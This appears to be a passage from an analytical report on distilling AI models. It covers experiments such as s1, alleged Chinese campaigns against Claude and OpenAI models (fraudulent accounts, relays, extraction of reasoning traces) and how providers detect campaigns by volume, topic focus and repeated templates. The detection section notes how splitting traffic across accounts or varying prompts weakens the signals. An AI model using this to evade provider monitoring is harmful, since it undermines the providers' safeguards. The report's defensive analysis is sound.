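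*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to reasoning, and used tests with definite answers. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre processors. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. Making the student think for longer before answering raised its score further, to 56.7%.

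Only about 54% of the answers in that training set were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples only activated the ability. If so, s1 falls in Khilar's elicitation regime, though at a much larger scale and on much harder problems.

The researchers in this project sent Gemini 59,029 questions and then chose the best thousand for training, mainly by difficulty, variety and the length of the reasoning. This selection reduced the computing needed for training but not the number of requests Google received, so the relevant number for a provider is 59,029 rather than 1,000. A student trained on a random thousand from the filtered collection scored 36.7% on AIME, while one trained on the whole collection scored 53.3%.

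These differences are uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The full collection beat the chosen thousand by one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points in favor of the chosen thousand to 20 points in favor of the full collection.

### What hundreds of thousands of pairs add

In the best-known large example, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its own model. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek built these smaller models, which had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on open Qwen and Llama models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the training set had about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples.

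DeepSeek also tried training small models directly with reinforcement learning, but the students that copied R1 did better, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A small model can therefore learn more effectively by imitating a strong teacher than from its own attempts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the larger students beat o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on some coding and mathematics tests.

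Muennighoff and colleagues compared one of these students with other 32-billion-parameter students on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 (without extra thinking time) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
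| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1 student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The rows don't form a smooth curve because the teachers and selection methods differ. Sky-T1 used 17 times as many examples as s1 but scored lower on two of the three tests. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they share a teacher. With 47 times as many examples, the score rose by 1.3 points on MATH-500, 4.0 on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 on AIME.

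The same model can therefore be in both regimes at once. On the easier problems of MATH-500, a thousand examples elicited nearly as much ability as 800,000 did, but on AIME the model still had a good deal left to learn. A copier who wants the hardest skills has reason to keep collecting exchanges long after the student's scores on easier tests have levelled off.

An outside copier would find it hard to repeat what DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all of its reasoning traces. DeepSeek also produced its reasoning examples by generating answers and throwing out the bad ones, so it generated more answers than it kept.

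### Coding and agentic work

Much of the commercial interest is now in agentic skills, the ability to carry out long, multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming terminal. There is less evidence about how a copier's gain in these skills depends on the number of exchanges. Totals such as the roughly 490,000 examples in Nvidia's terminal project show how many researchers chose to collect, not the minimum they needed.

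Hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection when the model uses tools, because the provider must still reveal the model's actions for the customer's software to carry them out. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained tool-using students on the actions of frontier models, without the reasoning behind them. With a specially designed training method, these students outperformed others trained on the full reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The reasoning mattered more for smaller students.

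Plain fine-tuning seems to capture a good part of the available gain, but not all of it. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult a stronger model while training on long tasks, but was tested alone. The student succeeded on 55.4% of tasks when it learned by imitating the responses it had produced with help, and on 59.8% when training instead used those assisted attempts to score its unassisted ones. A version that learned only from its own unassisted successes reached 52.1%.

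Some copying doesn't involve fine-tuning. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) compared a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks and turned the differences into written lessons, which the student read before each new task. This worked better than one pass of fine-tuning and was competitive with several passes. A provider that assumes every copier needs enough data to retrain a model could miss this kind of copying.

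The companies with the most relevant data have published little of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the detected campaigns used, but it doesn't say how many. The smallest total it gives for a campaign is just over 400,000 exchanges, so the statement would be true whether a copier needed 1,000 exchanges or 300,000.

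Anthropic also says that the gains can extend well beyond the subjects of the exchanges, even to dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 finding that imitation helped only on the tasks the training data covered. Both could be true if general reasoning transfers between subjects but factual knowledge doesn't. However, Anthropic has not published the experiments, and it has a commercial interest in how seriously governments take distillation.

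Real campaigns collect millions of exchanges, even though useful copying takes fewer, because extra exchanges are cheap and a single agentic example can use up many of them. Many exchanges also never become training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in ten days to the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already harvested.

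A defender should therefore expect a very wide range of volumes. Bringing out a skill that a student model already has may take only a few hundred exchanges, too few for any volume threshold to distinguish from normal use. A project like s1 sends tens of thousands. A company that wants to improve a large model at several difficult skills has good reason to send hundreds of thousands or more, and traffic monitoring is most likely to detect copying on this scale.

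### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

In January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built its model with knowledge distilled from OpenAI's. Wildeford and Bearman quote this remark in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* and argue for sanctions against the companies involved. They describe the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed", and accept that Chinese companies make real advances of their own. Their case for acting doesn't depend on a large estimate, because they think copying costs so little that even a moderate benefit will encourage more of it.

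Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3, doubts that distillation is a crucial factor for Chinese LLMs. He explained why in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after Anthropic's first public accusations in February 2026. Anthropic had attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which Lambert thought too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model. It had attributed more than 16 million in total to the other two companies it named, Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

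That estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for agentic work. At 600 tokens each, the length of an ordinary question and answer, the same exchanges would contain only about 10 billion tokens. Long agentic sessions also tend to resend the earlier conversation with every request, so a token count can include the same text many times. In September 2026, after Lambert wrote, Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, which weakens the argument that DeepSeek's copying was too small to matter.

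Lambert's other arguments don't depend on volume. One is that another model's data is hard to use. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a good teacher's outputs, because the new data interacts with the rest of the training in ways that are hard to predict. Published experiments support this. Gudibande and colleagues saw losses with their broad data, and in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks at least one ended up below its starting point. A company can work through these problems by experiment if it has skilled researchers and its own computing power.

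Lambert also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another company's model can't do for it. The results for small R1 students are consistent with this, because R1 itself learned through reinforcement learning before anyone copied it. But a teacher can help by writing the practice tasks or grading the attempts. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs and that Xiaomi, another Chinese company, used it to produce data for both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Lambert's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the value of harvested pairs than the value of access to the teacher.

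Access may be worth most to companies short of hardware. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that can't buy enough advanced chips can pay to use a model that runs on someone else's. On this view, the harvested data may save a Chinese developer time and money even where the developer could have reached the same result without it.

The most direct way to measure what the harvested data contributed would be to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without it, and compare the results. Only the developers accused of copying have the data and the training systems to do that. Outsiders can count exchanges and compare finished models, but a developer's new model usually differs from its previous one in many other ways, including its size, its original training data and its reinforcement learning.

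## What providers and governments have reported

Almost all published numbers about copying campaigns come from the company whose model was targeted. Outsiders can't see the request logs or account records behind these numbers, so they can check them only against other published facts. The reported totals grew quickly during 2026. In February, Anthropic counted just over 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies, and in September it attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba alone.

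### The February disclosures

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek used obfuscated methods and linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI traced most such activity to China and occasionally saw signs of it from Russia.

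The same month, Google disclosed a campaign against its Gemini models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, puts its size at 100,000 queries. One person could have paid for that many short exchanges at the prices assumed earlier.

Anthropic's disclosure on 23 February was far more detailed. It counted about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. Its main evidence of copying was that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, and it gave one sample prompt as an illustration. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to these companies using IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure that the accounts shared. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors.

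Anthropic's evidence for who ran each campaign differed by company. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. For Moonshot, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of its traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also switch quickly to new models, so the switch is more useful for understanding the campaign than for proving who ran it.

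Anthropic gave no start or end dates, so daily rates can't be calculated. All 24,000 accounts together averaged about 690 exchanges each. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so it averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account, about five times the overall average.

These totals include more than ordinary pairs of prompts and answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, explain the reasoning behind completed responses and rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form acceptable to Chinese censors. Moonshot tried to extract reasoning traces in a later phase. Anthropic didn't break the totals down by type, so outsiders can't tell how many exchanges were suitable for plain fine-tuning.

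### Accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot

In a memo on 23 April, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios also accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He argued that copying lets them release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo referred to information held by the US government. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

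In June, Anthropic wrote to the US Senate accusing Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, gives the letter's figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Kratsios soon accused the company of having distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make it. He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. Moonshot denied that K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

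Outsiders had some evidence of their own in this case. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

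A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on text written by Claude, but that text could have come from the public web or a data vendor. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some Kimi customers' requests to Claude. If it did, a few of those answers might have come from Claude itself. Running K3's weights on independent hardware would rule out forwarding, but Moonshot had not yet released them when The Insider reported the analysis. That test would still not show where the training text came from.

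Other researchers were unconvinced by the White House's claim. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to the lack of published evidence, and some to K3's technical innovations. The timing also limits what the claim can mean. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a little over five weeks before K3 came out, which is long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model but hardly long enough to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch.

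### What Anthropic reported in September

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives exchange totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What they included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Answers with reasoning traces |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded customer requests, reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded customer requests, reasoning traces |
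| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning of harvested traces, with some grading and task-writing |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Answers to its own users' past requests, grading, invented dialogues |

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. None of the totals covers only harvested prompt-answer pairs. Alibaba's comes closest, because Anthropic says the company turned the transcripts into fine-tuning data for its Qwen models, but those transcripts contained reasoning traces as well as answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 151 million exchanges include that work.

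The June letter's figure of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba over 45 days comes to 640,000 a day. Even if all of them fell within the May-to-July period, the remaining 122 million would have arrived between 6 June and the end of July, at about 2.2 million a day. That fits the reported peak of nearly 3 million. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed in June. Anthropic doesn't specify which happened, but either would be a problem for a provider relying on bans.

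Anthropic describes two main pools of accounts behind the campaign. After it banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Several companies were evidently buying access from the same relays, so an account can't be assigned to one company. Anthropic must have divided the requests among the companies in some other way, but it hasn't published its method.

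Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model received Claude's answers. It says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It also says that DeepSeek selected customers who were using coding tools made by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

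Requests like these come from real users, and Anthropic found confidential material in them. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had submitted internal code and working passwords, apparently believing that only Kimi would process them. The forwarding claims are easier to check than most of Anthropic's other claims because customers who kept records of their conversations could in principle help confirm or refute them.

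Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo models, then sent the same conversations to Claude and kept Claude's answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect conversations for this purpose. It suspects this because most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. A company might also extend a free trial because it is popular, so the suspicion about motive is much weaker than the claim that the traffic existed.

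According to Anthropic, some of the data that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used came from data vendors, which sold it transcripts of conversations that other people had held with Claude through intermediaries. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need to send the provider any requests, and neither does one that uses public conversations, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a relay through a shell company. The relay sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect users' exchanges with the models. The narrow selection is consistent with that, but an ordinary reseller might also offer only the most popular foreign models. The inference depends heavily on the claim that MiniMax secretly owns the relay, and Anthropic has published no documents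 to support that claim.

### OpenAI's campaign in July

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to obtain its models' protected reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the campaign's pattern. OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

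News coverage also gives a larger figure of 15,000 users, but two articles explain it differently. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* says that a further investigation found related prompts across a cluster of 15,000 users. Johnson's account means the campaign almost quadrupled in three days, while the Tribune's means OpenAI may have recognised more of it afterwards.

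The 16,000 requests were attempts, some of which may have failed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate, didn't name the models involved and didn't say how many users had links to Moonshot. The requests also targeted hidden reasoning, so OpenAI's figure can't be used to estimate how many ordinary answers anyone collected.

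OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it wasn't clear whether everyone involved belonged to a single group. Johnson points out that the company published no technical evidence for this and, when asked, declined to share more "for security reasons". That may be sensible, because publishing the clues that exposed one campaign would help others avoid detection, but it means readers have only OpenAI's statement to support the attribution.

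Independent research supports one part of the account. In early July, researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that protected reasoning could leak from them. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported. The findings make it credible that someone could have obtained the reasoning, but they provide no evidence about who tried.

### Exchanges per account

The published figures allow rough estimates of how busy each account was. Each rate in this table is the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts and by the number of days.

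| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 857 |
| Zhipu, reasoning pipeline | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 282 |
| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
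| OpenAI's July campaign | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | About 2 |

The busiest accounts sent over 400 times as many exchanges a day as the least busy. An account that sends two or six requests a day looks like an occasional user. Even 857 requests a day could come from one honest programmer, because a coding agent may send a new request after every command it runs.

Part of the spread comes from differences in what the companies counted. The two Alibaba rows differ by a factor of more than 30, although they describe traffic only a few months apart. The peak figure covers the accounts used on a single day, while the June letter covers all the accounts used over 45 days, many of which may have been banned soon after they started. Dividing by the full 45 days understates how busy those accounts were while they were active. The same problem could affect the Xiaomi and Moonshot rows.

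Zhipu's rate depends on which exchanges are counted. The table counts only the 770,609 that passed through a step for cleaning reasoning traces. If the same 273 accounts sent all of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges in those ten days, the rate would be about 1,100 exchanges per account per day. Cleaning and grading usually involve sending text that the copier already has, so a high rate for this work is a poor guide to how fast a copier collects new answers.

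All the rates are averages. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts could have included a few hundred very busy ones and thousands that sent almost nothing, and a provider with the logs would treat the two groups quite differently.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA, put the accusations in an official security warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and recommend defences to the American companies.

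In most of the specific allegations, the agencies name both a Chinese company and the models it supposedly copied. They say that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service skills. They accuse MiniMax of using Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 around the same time, and StepFun of using several Claude and GPT models for Step 4 between late 2025 and early 2026. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also accuse Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

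The dates in the section on DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say the company distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve came out later. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has sold models with similar names, but none with those exact names.

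DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the whole series, which would explain some of the errors. It would not explain how DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of the year. The broader charge could still be true, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available before R1, but the errors make the list unreliable as evidence of what the original R1 learned from.

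The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. This suggests that the agencies listed models Moonshot had used without separating permitted from illicit use.

The agencies also repeat the claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic is best placed to support this claim, but doesn't confirm it in its own report, published the same month. Anthropic says the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older class of Claude model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

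The agencies also say that the well-known $5.6 million training cost from DeepSeek's V3 technical report is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If they mean the price DeepSeek paid for the data, including it would change the total little, since a million exchanges with detailed working would cost only about $60,600 at the prices assumed earlier. The objection makes more sense if they mean the data's value, since DeepSeek may have gained something that would have cost far more to develop on its own.

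The advisory's broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Volume alone is weak evidence for this, and Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that outsiders have difficulty measuring the benefit of any particular campaign.

The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web stresses is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

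### Replies from China and from other companies

None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Alibaba had also not answered questions from the state-run newspaper Global Times about the June letter. Moonshot's denial about Kimi K3 is the clearest reply from an accused company, and it came two months before Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude.

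China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Global Times article. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies offered no evidence.

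The ministry's argument that distillation is common practice doesn't address the accusation that the companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The ministry said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. This may well be true, but Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models under licences that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

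Some other critics have interests of their own. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), also from Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime. Tian describes Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying Claude transcripts.

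Large American companies have also objected, mainly to the restrictions that might follow from the accusations. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Caixin Global's summary, the signatories urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial measures. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose sweeping restrictions because it sells chips to developers worldwide. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial reason to want protection from cheaper rivals.

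### How far to trust the attributions

Anthropic has a political as well as a commercial interest in reporting distillation. It supports American limits on exporting advanced chips, and in its February disclosure it argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is. If so, Chinese companies' success is not evidence that the limits have failed. Anthropic can still be correct, but the political benefit gives it less reason to look for innocent explanations.

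The best evidence for the accusations is that they overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI each accused DeepSeek in February, and each linked Moonshot staff or associates to suspicious accounts on its own service. Five companies appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's September list. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime, so neither list is simply a copy of the other.

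This agreement is weaker evidence because the sources are not fully independent. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum in April, and Caixin Global describes the two American developers as strong supporters of the government's investigation. A mistaken attribution by one company could therefore have spread to the others. The February accusations are less exposed to this problem because they came before the April arrangement, although Anthropic was already comparing some findings with industry partners.

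The claim that relays sell large-scale access to American models is well supported, because Johnson reports that experts at Google and other security companies describe the same market for accounts. The link to particular Chinese developers is probably right in most cases, given how many kinds of evidence Anthropic describes, but outsiders can't inspect any of that evidence. The exact totals are even less certain, because they depend on how each company decided which requests belonged to a campaign.

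A lawsuit could force the American developers to disclose some of this evidence, because the accused could demand the logs and have their own experts examine them. So far they have preferred to lobby the government. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that this is because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to sue over it.

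## Why volume, narrow focus and repeated structure give a campaign away

Anthropic's February disclosure included one example prompt, which it described as an approximation of those behind its figures. The prompt begins, "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge", and then asks for insights drawn from real data, with complete and transparent reasoning.

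An honest business could easily send this prompt. Developers often begin by giving a model a role and a goal, and a manager who plans to act on an analysis wants to check the reasoning behind it. Someone copying the model also wants that reasoning, to use as training data, so you can't tell who sent the prompt from its text alone.

But Anthropic saw variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Hundreds of separate businesses might want data analysis, but they wouldn't normally word their requests alike. No single account needs to stand out, because if 300 accounts sent 30,000 of these prompts between them, they would average only 100 each. The evidence is the number of prompts across all the accounts, their shared subject and their similar wording, which all result from the way people make training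 data.

Another hallmark, according to Anthropic, is content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. This is of limited help in distinguishing campaigns from honest use, because honest customers also pay for the skills most worth copying, such as programming and agentic work.

### Volume

A campaign needs at least one exchange for every pair it harvests, so collecting many pairs produces high volume. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers aim to generate millions of responses. High volume is a sign of large campaigns, but not all copying produces it, because bringing out a skill the model being trained already has takes few pairs.

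A provider can measure volume for each account and for a group. If account *a* sends $n_a$ exchanges in *d* days, its daily rate is $n_a/d$, and the rate for a group *G* is

$$V_G = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a\in G} n_a.$$

Spreading a campaign over more accounts lowers the number of exchanges per account but not the total. A million exchanges in 30 days is about 33,000 a day, which would be conspicuous on a single personal account. Split among 5,000 accounts, that is fewer than seven a day each.

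Either rate needs a suitable comparison. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend checking usage against the type of subscription and looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They report that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk. Because the fee is flat, each exchange costs least when the buyer uses the whole allowance. Most individual subscribers have no reason to use that much.

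Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists continuous use with no idle periods as another of the agencies' indicators. People sleep and take weekends off, so continuous use suggests a program, but that program could be an honest company's overnight processing job. These checks also use account records and timestamps, which a monitor can't get from the queries alone.

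### Narrow focus

Training on ordinary chat did not improve Khilar's small student model, so a copier with a fixed budget has good reason to spend it on the target skill. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, Alibaba concentrated on agentic tasks, software engineering, long tasks and kernel development, a specialised kind of low-level programming.

A simple measure of focus compares a topic's share of a group's queries with its usual share. If *k* of the group's *N* queries concern the topic, and its share of ordinary traffic is *p*, the ratio is

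$$\text{lift} = \frac{k/N}{p}.$$

When a topic normally makes up 1.5% of queries, a group that devotes 30% of its queries to it has a lift of 20. The highest possible lift is 1/*p*, where *p* is the topic's normal share of queries, or about 67 for this topic. If programming made up 40% of ordinary traffic, a group that asked about nothing else would have a lift of only 2.5. Focus on an unusual skill is therefore much easier to notice, so a provider needs fairly fine categories, such as kernel development instead of programming.

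Finer categories produce more false alarms. A provider that checks 1,000 topics, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about ten false alarms per check. The provider must also measure each topic's usual share among comparable customers. Programming is probably far more common among API customers than among people chatting on a website, so a baseline taken from website chats would make ordinary developers look suspicious.

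Some campaigns cover many topics because a company building a general-purpose model wants many skills. The agencies say DeepSeek copied capabilities in legal work, creative writing, question answering, coaching and agentic tasks. If these allegations are right, the company's traffic as a whole might show only a modest increase on any one topic. A single batch of requests or group of accounts could still have a clear focus, since someone who wants legal examples will probably generate them together.

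### Repeated structure

Mass-produced prompts usually combine fixed text with a part that changes, such as a topic, a dataset or a question. The copier also benefits from getting every answer in the same format, because a program has to turn the answers into training examples.

Anthropic says the software behind Alibaba's campaign added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude put its reasoning inside text tags before the final answer. Consistent tags would let a program separate the reasoning from the answer. Khilar writes that this shared prompt linked the campaign's accounts, but Anthropic doesn't say in its own description how it linked them.

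Prompts can have the same form even when their content is varied, and a copier has reason to want both. Varied questions give the student more to learn from, while a fixed template makes them cheap to produce. Take two prompts that both open with Anthropic's 35-word example. One continues, "Did waiting times at these six hospitals fall after managers hired forty more nurses?" The other continues, "Which coffee shops lose most customers when rain is forecast on a weekday morning?" Each question has 14 words, and they have none in common. On ROUGE-L, the measure of overlapping wording used to remove duplicates from training data, the questions score 0. The complete prompts score

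$$\frac{2\times 35}{49+49} = 0.71.$$

That is just above the limit of 0.7 at which Self-Instruct and Alpaca discarded an instruction as a near-duplicate. A copier who applies the filter only to the questions would keep both, while a provider that compares the complete prompts would find them very similar. Comparing the openings and the questions separately is therefore useful. Similar openings may mean the senders are using the same template, and the questions show what they are using it for.

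To assess a group of accounts, a provider can pair prompts from different accounts and calculate the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds some limit. Pairs from the same account should not count, because an ordinary application often puts the same instructions in front of every request. Suppose 60% of the group's prompts use one template, compared with 2% of ordinary prompts. About 36% of the group's pairs will both use it (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 0.04% of ordinary pairs, so matching pairs are 900 times as common in the group even though the template is only 30 times as common.

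The number of prompt pairs grows quickly, from about 18 million for 6,000 prompts to 500 billion for a million. A provider with heavy traffic would first have to group similar prompts, for example by their embeddings, and compare wording only within each group. It would also need to allow for small changes in wording, since Anthropic describes variations of a prompt rather than exact copies. Anthropic hasn't published similarity scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the variations were.

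Repetition is also common among innocent users. Khilar expected ordinary groups to send more clumps of near-identical prompts than copiers, who usually remove duplicates from their generated questions, and designed a detector around this difference. The tests didn't support the idea. Adding exact repeats to a mathematics campaign reduced detection only from 79% of weeks to 73%, and the detector caught campaigns with a fixed template in 94% of weeks. It responded mainly to the concentration on an unusual topic. A provider that wants to use repeated wording as evidence therefore needs to measure it directly and compare it with the repetition in its ordinary traffic.

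### Pooling weak evidence from many accounts

Suppose 1.5% of ordinary queries concern a certain topic. This is realistic for at least one case, since Khilar found that 1.48% of queries in WildChat were relevant to a mathematics campaign, although WildChat contains consumer chats, not API traffic. Now suppose a campaign has 200 accounts, each sends 30 queries, and 5% of those queries concern the topic.

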